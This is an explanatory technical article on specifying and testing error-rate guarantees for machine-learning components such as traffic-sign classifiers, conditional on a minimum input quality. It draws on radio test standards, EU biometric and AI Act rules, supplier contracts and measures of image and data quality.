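# Guaranteeing the output quality of a learned component when its input meets a minimum quality

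## What a conditional guarantee says and why it is wanted

A conditional guarantee limits how often a learned component gives a wrong output when its input meets a minimum quality. For example, a carmaker buying a camera system that reads traffic signs might ask that it misread at most one sign in a hundred when the image reaches a specified clarity. Buyers and regulators want the condition because learned components do much worse on poor input. A limit that had to hold for every image, including those from a lens covered in mud, would be too loose to be useful.

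A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. A neural network, the best-known kind, contains many adjustable values, and training changes them step by step until the outputs agree with a set of examples. Kläs (2018) notes in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* that developers can therefore specify the expected behaviour of such a component only in part, and cannot assure that it will behave as expected in all cases. For example, nobody can write down every pattern of pixels that counts as a stop sign, which is why engineers train a network for the task. Since correct behaviour cannot be assured in every case, the practical question is how often the component is wrong.

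An error rate is the share of a defined set of inputs on which the output is wrong in a defined way. It depends on both definitions. The same classifier will have one error rate on motorway signs at noon and another on all signs at all hours, and the rate changes again if missed signs count as errors alongside misread ones. A test on a sample can only estimate the true rate, so a careful supplier states a limit on the rate together with a confidence level, which is how often the method used to calculate the limit would give a correct one if testers repeated the whole test many times.

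The guarantee also depends on where the component begins. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) counts the data pipeline, which turns data from upstream parts of the system into inputs for the trained model, as part of the component. A pipeline that shrinks or compresses images can spoil a good camera image, so the guarantee should state whether input quality is measured before or after the pipeline.

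### Input quality and training data

In machine learning, "data quality" often refers to the quality of training data. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026), a paper on data collection for vehicles, uses the definition in the international standard ISO 5259, which says that data have quality when they meet an organisation's requirements for a specific context. This is commonly shortened to "fitness for use".

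Input quality is also a kind of fitness for use, but it describes an input, or a stream of inputs, received during operation, and the use is the decision the component has to make from it. It can be low when the quality of the training data is high, and the reverse. A classifier trained on excellent photographs may still receive an image taken through a dirty lens, and careless labelling of the training photographs may lead a classifier to misread a perfect image. A blurred photograph with a correct label can even be good training data, because it prepares the network for blur, but it is a poor input when the car has to act on it. Training data influence how low the error rate can go, but the condition in a conditional guarantee concerns only the inputs received during operation.

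To state that condition, engineers need a quality measure (a number or category that they can compute for each input) and a minimum level at or above which the guarantee is meant to hold.

### An invented example

Take an invented traffic-sign classifier, with invented figures throughout. For every image, software in the car computes a quality measure q between 0 (useless) and 1 (as clear as the camera can deliver). The buyer requires the classifier to err on at most 1% of inputs with q of 0.6 or more. In the notation of probability:

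P(wrong | q ≥ 0.6) ≤ 0.01

The vertical bar means "given that". The conditional probability is the share of images with q of at least 0.6 that the classifier gets wrong.

Suppose that in use 90% of images reach the minimum level and the classifier errs on 0.5% of them, while the other 10% fall short and it errs on 20% of those. For 10,000 images the count looks like this:

| Images | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
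|---|---|---|---|
| q of 0.6 or more | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% |
| q below 0.6 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 245 | 2.45% |

The classifier easily meets the requirement, but a buyer who had asked for an error rate of 1% over all images would have rejected it. A buyer who knew only the overall error rate of 2.45% would have learned little about how the classifier performs on either clear or poor images, because that rate is almost five times the rate for the clear ones and about one eighth of the rate for the poor ones. The overall rate also doesn't show that the poorest tenth of the images causes 200 of the 245 mistakes. A check that rejected those images (an input gate) would remove most of the errors, but it would leave the car without an answer one time in ten.

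The overall error rate also depends on the weather. If a foggy month raises the share of poor images from 10% to 30%, the overall error rate climbs to 6.35%, even though the classifier and its error rate within each group haven't changed. A conditional error rate is steadier, at least as long as the kinds of images within each group stay much the same.

However, the requirement leaves several things open. It sets no limit on errors for images below 0.6, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and still pass. It also does not require many images to reach that level, so a supplier could meet it with a camera that delivers one good image a day. Finally, it does not specify whether the 1% applies to the average over all images above the level or to each degree of quality above it, which affects how the claim must be tested.

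### The precedent of the radio receiver

Radio engineers have long used guarantees of this form. A receiver turns a signal into bits, and it gets more of them wrong when the signal is too weak. *TS 25.101* (2013), a specification for third-generation mobile phones from the standards partnership 3GPP, defines a "reference sensitivity level". This is the minimum average power at the phone's antenna port at which the bit error rate must still be at most 0.001. Received power is the measure of input quality here, and the reference sensitivity level is the minimum.

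Such a figure depends on detailed test conditions. In the basic sensitivity test from *BR/EDR Radio Physical Layer (RF)* (2025), a test suite by Bluetooth SIG, the industry body for Bluetooth, the tester feeds the receiver a signal at −70 dBm, a ten-billionth of a watt. The device sends back what it has received, and the tester compares at least 1,600,000 returned bits with the originals. The device passes if no more than 0.1% of them are wrong. The tester repeats the measurement at a low, a middle and a high frequency. The test signal cycles through ten sets of deliberate flaws in frequency, modulation and timing, so that the receiver has to cope with a less than ideal transmitter.

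The test also defines what counts as an error. The calculation includes only the payload, the part of a packet that carries the user's data, and the tester disregards any packet the device cannot return. A lost packet is therefore not an error in this test, even though it may annoy someone listening to music.

The arrangement works because signal power is a physical quantity with a unit, defined independently of the receiver under test. Laboratories can measure it well. Bluetooth SIG asks for an uncertainty of 1.2 decibels or better, a factor of about 1.3, and has allowed for that uncertainty in the pass and fail limits. Testers can also produce whatever power they want, and over the relevant range, more power is known to reduce errors. For Bluetooth's faster data modes, the limit is one wrong bit in 10,000 at −70 dBm and one in 100,000 at −60 dBm, where the signal is ten times as strong.

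Even for a radio, signal power alone would not guarantee good reception. Another transmitter can interfere with a strong signal, so the Bluetooth suite includes separate tests with interfering signals. It also includes a test at a specified maximum power, because a receiver must cope with very strong signals. The normal test conditions include a temperature between 15 and 35 °C. The guarantee can be stated with a single number because engineers have fixed, or tested separately, the other things that could spoil reception.

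### Why deep learning lacks such a number

An image has no obvious counterpart to received power. Software can measure its sharpness, brightness or resolution, but whether the image is good enough depends on the decision it is used for. An image sharp enough to recognise a stop sign by its shape may be too blurred to tell a speed limit of 60 from one of 80. *From Big Data to Fast Data* states that the quality of datasets "is not a measurable quantity", and breaks quality down into characteristics, each with its own metrics. That remark concerns collections of data, but the same difficulty arises for a single input.

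*Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* (Heyn, 2021) gives the example of an object recogniser built with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The recogniser comes with a promised accuracy, and people regard its requirements as fulfilled as long as it reaches that accuracy, even though it will sometimes miss an object or report one that is not there. Its accuracy may depend on the quality of the input and on the context, especially how well the context matches the training data. Yet Heyn writes that developers have "no proper system to determine and manage the required quality" of the data.

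One of Heyn's examples is a detector for electric arcs in a switchboard. A sensor unit combines an infrared camera with temperature and magnetic-field sensors. A trained model has to recognise an arc within a few milliseconds so that a circuit breaker can cut the power before the arc injures someone or damages equipment. The developers train and test the model until it performs well on all the arcs they know. When the components age, the loads change, or a technician installs an identical unit in another switchboard, the arcs no longer look the same, and nobody can guarantee that the model still detects them well enough.

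Another example is automatic emergency braking, for which Heyn gives a typical safety requirement: "Unwanted emergency braking shall not occur." This allows no errors, but the component that recognises pedestrians will always make some. In darkness or heavy fog the camera may be useless, and Heyn suggests that a future car could then reassign the camera's computing power to the radar. To do so, the car would need to detect when the camera image had fallen below a minimum quality.

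Interviews with practitioners support this. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who worked with learned components for critical uses, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. Five reported difficulty defining metrics for checks during operation. One recalled being told to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Five found no suitable guidance in the safety standards their companies used, and one of them pointed out that ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers acceptable fault rates for hardware but not for software.

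*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), based on interviews with 19 experts at five companies, describes a related difficulty in connecting the quality of the data and their labels with the quality of the model, and both with how well the finished perception system works. The samples are too small to show how common this difficulty is across industry. It remained in 2026, when Lewis and colleagues left data quality out of their list of properties to test in a learned component because, they said, it needs a model of its own. They named that model as a next step.

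### Three sources of error

Poor input is one of several reasons a learned component goes wrong, and a guarantee based on input quality can deal only with that one. Kläs divides these reasons into three sources, as he and Vollmer had proposed earlier.

Part of the error comes from the model's own limits, called model fit. A trained model is an approximation and will make some mistakes even on clear images of the kind it was built for. Low resolution, bad light or a lack of focus raises the error further, and Kläs attributes this increase to data quality. In the invented example, the 0.5% error on clear images is roughly the part due to model fit, and most of the rise to 20% would be due to poor input. This split is valid only if the poor images otherwise resemble the clear ones. If most of them came from country roads with unusual signs, part of the rise would have another cause.

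The remaining source is use outside the intended scope. Kläs gives the example of a scope that covers all valid traffic signs erected in Germany, as perceived by passenger cars in 2016. If a classifier tested on German signs is used in the United States, it is outside that scope, and the statistical guarantees from the test no longer apply. Heyn's arc detector has the same problem in a different switchboard, even if its sensors work perfectly.

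A measure of image quality does not protect against unfamiliar inputs. A sharp, well-lit photograph of an American sign could score 0.95 on q, and the classifier might still get it wrong because it was not trained on such signs. The guarantee must therefore also require the car to be within its operating conditions, which are the places, weather, equipment and uses for which the component is intended. In driving, engineers call these the operational design domain. The full promise in the example would then be that, within the operating conditions and for q of 0.6 or more, the classifier errs on at most 1% of inputs, with a stated confidence.

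Poor input and wrong scope sometimes overlap. Fog makes an image worse, but if the developers never collected images in fog, it also takes the classifier outside the conditions they tested. The division is still useful because it helps identify a remedy. More or better training data may reduce the error that comes from the model itself, whereas poor input and wrong scope need to be detected while the car is on the road.

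The classifier may be bad at detecting poor input by itself. Kläs points out that an image's low resolution is a good reason to trust the result less, but knowing about it does not help to recognise the object in the image. Many training methods therefore discard such information as useless for the task. One solution he mentions is to use separate models for the output and its uncertainty, and the same reasoning supports computing q outside the classifier.

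## Writing a requirement that can be tested

A buyer of the sign classifier might start with the sentence "The classifier shall read traffic signs reliably when the image quality is adequate." No laboratory can test this. One tester might count a missed sign as an error and another might ignore it, and each would have to decide alone which images are adequate. Before anyone runs a test, the buyer and the supplier have to agree on:

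- the failure they count
- the quality measure, and who computes it
- the minimum level
- the population of inputs, meaning the full set of inputs that the claim covers
- the error limit
- the confidence level
- what the system does when an input falls below the minimum.

### From a vague sentence to a complete one

A sign reader can name the wrong sign, miss a sign, or report one that is not there. Developers can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of another. For example, if they let the classifier report only the signs it scores very highly, it will misread fewer signs but miss more. A limit on misreadings alone is therefore a weak requirement, because developers can meet it by letting misses increase.

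The EU's rules for biometric checks at its borders fix two error rates together. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) covers the Entry/Exit System, a database of short-stay travellers from outside the EU. When the system compares a traveller's fingerprints with the prints stored for that person, it must miss fewer than 0.5% of true matches at a setting where it wrongly matches 0.05% of prints that belong to someone else. For faces, the limit on missed matches is 1% at the same rate of wrong matches.

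The decision also specifies a fingerprint quality metric, NFIQ version 2.0 or newer, from the US standards institute NIST. When a traveller's prints first enter the system, the member state computes the score at the border and the central system assesses quality again. For later comparisons the decision only recommends a check, and a state that cannot use NFIQ may use another metric, preferably one that correlates with it. The decision does not give the minimum score, which is set in separate technical specifications.

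A supplier with sole control of the quality measure q could give low scores to the images its classifier tends to get wrong, which would remove them from the test. Busch (2024), in *Biometric Sample Quality*, a presentation on face images for the Entry/Exit System, notes that a vendor's own quality measure might well predict the performance of that vendor's recogniser but also risks tying the buyer to the vendor. eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the system, describes a project that started in 2020 under the German information security office to develop an open-source face quality measure independent of any vendor. A neutral measure may predict a particular component's errors less well, but it lets a buyer hold two suppliers to the same condition.

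The minimum level can come from test results or from the point at which people also begin to misread the images. The requirement needs to include both the minimum level and the version of the software that computes q, because an update could shift every score.

The choice of population can change what a percentage means. A draft EU rule on intelligent speed assistance, which informs drivers of the speed limit, required the system to determine the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance driven. The requirement applied only to speed limits that met certain criteria, such as having a sign that was not damaged or covered. The European Transport Safety Council objected that the real figure could be much lower than 90%, and asked for at least 95%. A buyer should therefore ask what share of real inputs the population leaves out. The unit of counting also matters, because if testers count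 by distance, a few long motorway stretches can outweigh many short limits in towns.

The error limit must come from the system around the component. Lewis and colleagues call this a system-derived requirement, and observe that model developers often never learn what the system needs because they work in a separate team or for another company. When the researchers asked 22 practitioners which properties they test, accuracy was by far the most common answer. But developers can't judge an accuracy figure without knowing how the system uses the output. An error limit of 1% per image may be strict for a car that combines many images of each sign before it displays anything, but far too loose for one that brakes on a single image.

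Testers see only a sample, so a test can pass a component that should fail. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, a paper on how software development changes when behaviour depends on data, treats a requirement as an evaluation dataset, a list of measures and a threshold for each. A component is acceptable if it meets every threshold. The acceptance test is sound at level δ if

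P(the test accepts | the component is unacceptable) ≤ δ

With δ = 0.05, a classifier that breaks the limit will pass at most one time in twenty, which corresponds to a confidence level of 95%. This protects the buyer, but a supplier with a good classifier can still fail by bad luck, and that risk depends on the sample size.

Finally, the requirement has to cover inputs below the minimum, where the supplier has promised nothing about errors. Alenezi lists fallbacks including fixed rules, stored earlier answers and simpler models. A stored speed limit could be dangerous after a junction, so the carmaker might prefer a blank display. The buyer should also limit how often inputs fall below the minimum. The border rules, for example, set a target of zero for the share of registrations that fail because the biometric data are too poor.

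With all these choices made, the vague sentence becomes something like this, again with invented figures:

> On public roads in Germany, by day and by night, the classifier shall give the wrong sign type or no sign type for at most 1% of the images that show a listed sign 10 to 50 metres ahead. This limit applies separately to images with a quality score q from 0.6 to 0.7, from 0.7 to 0.8, from 0.8 to 0.9 and from 0.9 to 1. Version 3 of the buyer's quality software computes q from the camera image before any resizing. The supplier shall demonstrate with 95% confidence that the classifier meets each limit, using images drawn at random from the buyer's test drives. When q is below 0.6, the classifier shall report "no reading" and the car shall display no speed limit. At least 85% of the images shall have q of 0.6 or more.

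If the classifier gives no answer for an image of a clear sign, the requirement counts this as an error, so the supplier cannot avoid errors by having the classifier withhold answers. Reports of signs that are not there need a separate limit, because these images all contain a sign.

### Four readings of the same limit

The complete requirement applies the 1% to each quality band separately. The shorter wording, "if q is at least 0.6, the error rate is at most 1%", leaves this open and allows four readings:

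- **Every input:** for each single image with q of 0.6 or more, the probability of a wrong output is at most 1%.
- **Average:** of all images with q of 0.6 or more, taken together, at most 1% are wrong.
- **Every band:** within each quality band above 0.6, at most 1% are wrong.
- **Accepted inputs:** of all images that the input gate lets through, at most 1% are wrong.

Take the same 10,000 images as before, of which 9,000 reach 0.6 and 45 of those are wrong. Suppose the errors fall like this:

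| q | Images | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 1,500 | 9 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 3,000 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 4,000 | 7 | 0.18% |
| All from 0.6 | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% |

The classifier meets the limit on average, with half the permitted errors. It fails if the limit must hold in every band, because images scoring from 0.6 to 0.7 have an error rate of 4%. These images make up only 5% of the total, so they have little effect on the average. But on a wet evening, a driver may have an hour in which every image scores about 0.65. During that hour, the classifier makes four times as many mistakes as the buyer thought the guarantee allowed.

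Like the overall error rate, the average changes with the weather. Suppose that in a foggy month 2,500 of the 9,000 images fall between 0.6 and 0.7 instead of 500, while the other bands shrink in proportion. The classifier then misreads about 119 images, or 1.3%, and exceeds the 1% limit even though the classifier itself has not changed. Applying the limit to each band separately prevents this, as long as the kind of images within each band stays the same. The average is a weighted mean of the band rates, so it cannot exceed 1% if no band does.

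Whether the classifier meets a band limit depends on where the bands begin and end. If the supplier merged the three bands from 0.6 to 0.9, the merged band would contain 38 errors in 5,000 images, or 0.76%, and the classifier would pass. The parties should therefore fix the bands before the test. Narrower bands show in more detail how the error rate varies with input quality, but each band needs enough test images of its own.

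The limit for every input is much stricter, and its meaning is less obvious. A trained classifier normally gives the same output whenever it receives exactly the same image, so its error rate on any one image is either 0 or 100%. Read literally, a limit of 1% then allows no errors, and the 45 misread images break it. A more useful version applies the limit to repeated photographs of one sign under the same conditions, which differ slightly because of sensor noise. If the classifier misreads a sign with a sticker on it in 30 of 100 such photographs, it breaks the limit, however well it reads every other sign. Sampling can disprove a claim about every input but cannot prove it, because some images always remain untested.

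The limit for accepted inputs differs from the average only when the gate and the requirement use different measures. This can easily happen, since a laboratory may have time to compute q by a slow, accurate method while the car uses a quick estimate. Suppose the car's gate accepts 8,800 of the 9,000 good images, 42 of which are misread, and 300 of the 1,000 poor ones. At an error rate of 20%, the poor images add 60 errors. The rest of the car then receives 102 wrong readings among 9,100, or 1.12%. The classifier still meets its limit on images whose true q is at least 0.6, but the car does not get the promised error rate.

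A classifier that meets the limit for every input also meets it in every band, and a classifier that meets it in every band meets it on average. The reverse is not true in either case. For a safety function, a limit for every band is usually the most sensible claim that a sample can support, as long as the car's gate uses the same q as the test. If the gate uses a different q, the buyer also needs a limit on the errors among accepted inputs.

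### Contracts between suppliers

One company may supply the sign classifier and another the camera, and the carmaker then combines them. Engineers can divide responsibility between the companies with an assume-and-guarantee contract, in which each company promises a result if stated assumptions hold. A conditional guarantee already has this form, because the minimum level and the operating conditions are the assumptions and the error limit is the guarantee.

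The contracts work together when one company's guarantee covers another's assumption. For the invented car they could look like this:

| Company | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera supplier | A clean lens, a temperature between −20 and 50 °C | At least 85% of images with q of 0.6 or more |
| Classifier supplier | q of 0.6 or more, German roads | At most 1% errors in each quality band |
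| Carmaker | The guarantees of both suppliers | No display of a speed limit when q is below 0.6 |

Nobody in this table guarantees a clean lens, so the carmaker would have to add a washer or a check for dirt, or accept that the camera supplier's guarantee no longer holds on a muddy road. The main benefit of writing the contracts down is finding such gaps before production. The two suppliers also have to measure q at the same point in the data pipeline. Otherwise, the camera supplier's guarantee can't be used to meet the other supplier's input requirement.

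In *Navigating the EU AI Act*, Kelly, Zafar and colleagues (2024) apply such contracts to a car supply chain, with a traffic-sign recogniser as the worked example. Each company turns its assumptions into technical requirements for the companies it depends on. The example deals with explainability, meaning people's ability to understand why the recogniser gave an output. The provider assumes, among other things, that the recogniser can present the important factors behind its predictions in a form people understand. In return, the provider guarantees documentation of the design, development, licensing and usage restrictions. The contract includes no error rate. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that several qualities lack precise metrics, which is a particular problem in contracts because they need clear and measurable terms.

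Alenezi describes a related arrangement, the "data contract", in which the producer and the consumer of a data stream agree on its format, meaning, service levels and quality before anyone writes the software that carries it. A data contract between the camera and the classifier would be the natural place to define q.

A buyer should watch how much the supplier assumes in a requirement of this form, because each assumption weakens the promise and a long enough list can excuse almost any failure. After an accident, the companies would also argue about whether the assumptions held at the time. Each assumption therefore needs a check that someone can carry out during operation, and the car should record q with every reading.

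### Sets of camera conditions

A minimum level on one scale works only if a single number can express whether an image is good enough. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose listing the conditions of the camera instead. They argue that each performance requirement should name the conditions under which it has to hold, rather than leaving a separate requirement to cover how well the component withstands disturbance.

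Their example is pedestrian detection. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position, "under all conditions defined in" a numbered set. In the first set, the camera has no degradation. Further sets add conditions such as a scratched lens or a sensor out of position.

To find the sets, engineers first consult experts and list the factors that change the brightness or position of pixels. They give each factor a few states, such as normal, low and high, and note which states tend to occur together. Then they form all feasible combinations within each of five groups of factors. Every combination is a cell in a grid, and every cell leads to a requirement. Shahbeigi and colleagues present this as a position paper, with expert judgement that is only illustrative, and arrive at these sizes:

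| Group | Example of a factor | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between individual cameras | Misaligned lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics | 36 |
| Usage | Scratched lens | 108 |
| Environment | Low light | 12 |
| Interaction with the rest of the car | Distortion by the windscreen | 24 |

The five grids have 252 cells in total, which a large test programme could cover. But no grid contains combinations of states from different grids, such as a scratched lens in low light. Crossing all five grids, which Shahbeigi and colleagues do not do, would give 72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 cells, or about 80.6 million. Most companies could not collect even one test image per cell. Knowing which states occur together barely reduces this number. The paper cuts the usage grid from 144 combinations to 108, but the other four grids include every combination of their states. Shahbeigi and colleagues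 leave choosing the most critical sets to future work.

Two further points need attention before anyone uses such sets in a contract. First, the pedestrian requirement has no error limit, so read literally it allows no errors. Second, some states are defined by the result they should help to predict. Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest classing a scratch as "low" if AI perception can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs object detection. A guarantee that covers only low scratches would then be nearly circular, because it would cover only scratches already known to be tolerable. Engineers can avoid this by defining the states physically, for example by the length and depth of the scratch.

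Compared with a single q, the sets make it easier to trace a failure to its cause and to see which conditions nobody has tested. But they are harder to implement, because the car has to detect during operation that its lens is scratched or its sensor has moved. An engineer could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum q for each of a few condition sets.

### Why practitioners find such requirements hard to write

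Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, who described obstacles at almost every step. Besides the missing metrics and the unhelpful safety standards, they complained most often about the population of inputs. Six said they had no requirements for the variety of the data and no criteria for when a dataset was complete. One wanted to know how much of the data should come from darkness, rain or snow. Another pointed out that a requirement for images to contain a road doesn't specify what kind of road. Four reported that their companies lacked guidelines for selecting data, partly because people followed unwritten habits. Three were unsure about the operating conditions themselves.

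This uncertainty also affects the checks made while the car is in operation. Engineers can program the car to raise an alarm when an image is too dark, but only if the company set a minimum brightness for the images it collected during development. Several interviewees would have liked to rely on the confidence score that a model attaches to its own output, but they did not know what score would ensure a correct result.

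Four practitioners said that they could see only the model's inputs and outputs. One of them blamed the supplier, who did not want to reveal the details. Because they could not see inside the model, they could not predict how it might fail. Heyn and colleagues recommend that companies avoid restrictive protection of intellectual property. In a later survey of six specialists, four agreed with this recommendation, one was neutral and one disagreed. A conditional guarantee partly avoids the dispute, because a buyer can test a statement about inputs and outputs without seeing inside the model.

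Checks also have drawbacks that a requirement should allow for. They use computing power, which is limited in a car, and one interviewee had found that passing results through a second check reduced the number of correct detections. Another objected to companies shifting all responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, when safety should depend on both. The same objection applies to a requirement that sets a strict minimum for input quality but only a vague limit on errors for inputs that meet it.

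### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act contains the parts of a conditional guarantee but does not require anyone to combine them. Its main technical duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for listed uses such as recruitment and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it.

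The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no figure, and the Commission is to encourage the development of measurement methods. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. Such a plan could include a rule for inputs below the minimum quality. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions.

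The European Commission's text of *Article 13* comes closer to stating a condition. The instructions must give the level of accuracy for which the provider has tested the system and which users can expect, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. For a camera, these would include poor light or a dirty lens. The instructions must also include specifications for the input data "when appropriate". A provider could meet these requirements with a table of error rates by quality band and a minimum q. A provider might also try to meet them with one overall accuracy figure and a warning that fog may reduce performance, since the article does not require the provider to state how large the reduction is or how confident it is in the figure.

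The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions when using the system and to monitor its operation. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Where they control the input data, they must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This standard suits a collection of data better than a single input, such as a blurred image. A minimum quality for each input would therefore bind a deployer mainly through the instructions, and only if the provider has included it there.

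These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026, EUR-Lex), which amended the AI Act and is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amended Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to specify in a written agreement what information, capabilities and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are largely exempt. An assume-and-guarantee contract would fit naturally in such an agreement.

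Most of this does not apply to the traffic-sign classifier. The *Annex I* list on artificialintelligenceact.eu places the EU's motor-vehicle regulations among the product laws to which only a few articles of the Act apply, and those articles do not include 13, 15 or 26. A carmaker who wants a declared error rate and a minimum image quality has to get them through vehicle regulation or its own contract with the supplier.

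## Choosing how to measure input quality

So far, the quality score q has been a number that the buyer's software computes. To write that software, engineers have to decide what makes an input poor. An input may be incomplete, noisy, blurred or too late, or a damaged sensor may distort it. Each of these problems has its own units, and every measure sometimes gives a good score to an input that the component will get wrong.

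### Missing fields and frames

Completeness is the share of required values that are present. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a report from a European standards body, gives this formula for a single record:

completeness = required values present / required values in total

In ETSI's example, each record in an industrial pump's log should contain a time, the pump's identifier, a temperature, a vibration level and a pressure. One record has no vibration level and another has no temperature, so both are 80% complete. But a model that predicts pump failures might depend heavily on vibration and hardly at all on temperature, so the record without a vibration level could be useless to it and the other almost as good as a full one.

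*Preservation of Feature Stability in Machine Learning Under Data Uncertainty* (2024) uses a formula for how much a field matters to a classification. For each value v that the field can take, it compares how common v is in each pair of classes i and j:

rank of v = average over all pairs of |P(v | i) − P(v | j)|

A field's importance is the average rank of its values. Suppose that vibration is high in 70% of the records that precede a failure and in 10% of the others, while temperature is high in 30% and 25% respectively. If each field has only two values, high and normal, vibration has an importance of 0.6 and temperature 0.05. An engineer could use these figures to weight the fields, or could make vibration a required field. A supplier could give a separate guarantee for each pattern of missing fields.

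The formula evaluates each field separately, so it remains usable when other fields are missing. It therefore ranks a field low if it is informative only in combination with another, such as a temperature that is alarming only at low pressure. It also does not account for two sensors measuring the same thing, in which case losing one has little effect.

For a camera, completeness is the share of expected frames that arrive. If a camera should deliver 300 frames in ten seconds and 15 are lost, completeness is 95%. When the losses are scattered, the classifier still receives many frames of every sign. But if all 15 are consecutive, it receives none for half a second, in which time a car at motorway speed travels 15 metres. A limit on the longest gap between frames would detect such a run of losses.

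Completeness also doesn't measure whether the values are right. In another of ETSI's examples, a customer's age of 150 counts as present. Data from a frozen camera that sends the same picture 30 times a second would be 100% complete.

### Noise, blur and compression

Noise is random variation in the pixels, and engineers compare it with the signal by means of the signal-to-noise ratio. In decibels, this is

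20 × log₁₀(average signal / standard deviation of the noise)

A patch with an average brightness of 100 and noise with a standard deviation of 5 has a signal-to-noise ratio of 20, or 26 decibels. A higher ratio usually means a better image, but not always when the camera is moving. As *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications* explains, a longer exposure raises the ratio but also increases the risk of motion blur and overexposure. If most of the noise comes from the random arrival of light, an exposure four times as long doubles the ratio but also makes the motion blur four times as long. A quality measure based only on noise could therefore give a high score to an image too blurred for road signs to be read.

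A natural measure of blur is the width in pixels of the point spread function, which describes how a camera spreads the light from a single point over the image. In *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection*, Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon (2025) simulate this function and add the blur to computer-generated scenes free of optical distortion. They study how the size and shape of a camera's aperture affect tasks such as reading the digits on speed signs. Knowing the blur's width exactly would not be enough to predict errors, because the sign's size in the image also matters. A digit that is 30 pixels high at a distance of 10 metres is only 6 pixels high at 50 metres, where a blur 3 pixels wide does much more harm.

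In operation, software often estimates sharpness from the differences between neighbouring pixels. Noise increases those differences, so a grainy image can score as sharp. A focused picture of a blank wall scores as blurred because its neighbouring pixels barely differ.

Compression can be measured in bits stored per pixel. An uncompressed colour image typically has 24. The same number of bits per pixel can give different quality in different scenes, since one bit per pixel may preserve an empty road almost perfectly but blur the signs in a crowded street.

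### The age of a reading

A correct reading can still be too old to use. ETSI defines a reading's latency as the time from the event it describes to when the reading becomes available. It also defines a compliance rate, the share of readings that arrive within a time limit.

The average delay and the share of inputs that arrive on time can give opposite impressions. In ETSI's example, a bank wants 99% of card transactions to reach its fraud monitor within 120 seconds. Five transactions take 50, 95, 135, 33 and 160 seconds. The average is 94.6 seconds, which is within the limit, but only three of the five arrive on time. A guarantee for each input therefore needs a limit on the age of each reading, not on the average age.

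The acceptable age of an input depends on how fast the world changes. A car at 108 km/h travels 3 metres in 100 milliseconds, so a frame that old shows the scene from 3 metres back, while in a parked car the same frame is hardly out of date. ETSI also measures "freshness", the time since the last update divided by the expected interval between updates, and treats a value of 1 or less as fresh. By that measure, a speed-limit map with daily updates is still fresh twelve hours after the last update, even if a road crew put up a temporary limit an hour ago.

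Latency must also be measured from the time of the event that the data describe. *Mind the Gap*, Cooper's commentary on data-quality standards, describes a toll reader that records each car immediately but feeds a system that accumulates records throughout the day before processing them. The data can therefore be up to 24 hours old when they reach the next system. If software timestamps each record on arrival, it will report a latency near zero.

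### Sensor degradation

Damage to a sensor can cause any of these problems. Li, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection*, identified 30 "noise factors" that disturb a car's camera. The word noise is broader here than in the signal-to-noise ratio and covers anything that disturbs the camera's output. The factors fall into the five groups that Shahbeigi and colleagues later used for their sets of camera conditions. The examples below come from Shahbeigi and colleagues, and the units are suggestions:

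| Group | Examples | Possible unit |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing variation | Lens and sensor out of line, impure lens material | Tilt in degrees |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics, a mounting loosened by vibration | Shift of the picture in pixels |
| Usage | Scratches, dirt, a misplaced sensor | Share of the lens covered |
| Environment | Low light, extreme temperature | Light in lux, temperature in °C |
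| Interaction with the rest of the car | Windscreen curvature, electromagnetic interference, unstable power | Displacement of image points in pixels |

Li and colleagues considered whether each factor changes the frame rate, drops frames, or alters the brightness or position of pixels. The condition sets of Shahbeigi and colleagues cover only the factors that alter pixels, so a buyer who uses them needs a separate limit on lost frames.

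A quality score in physical units can still mislead. Dirt covering 2% of the lens may do no harm if it blocks the sky but hide many signs if it blocks the roadside. Factors also interact. Li and colleagues tested neural networks with a simulated obstruction and simulated windscreen distortion, first separately and then together. The performance loss with both was not simply the sum of the separate losses. An engineer who finds a tolerable level for each factor alone therefore still has to test them together.

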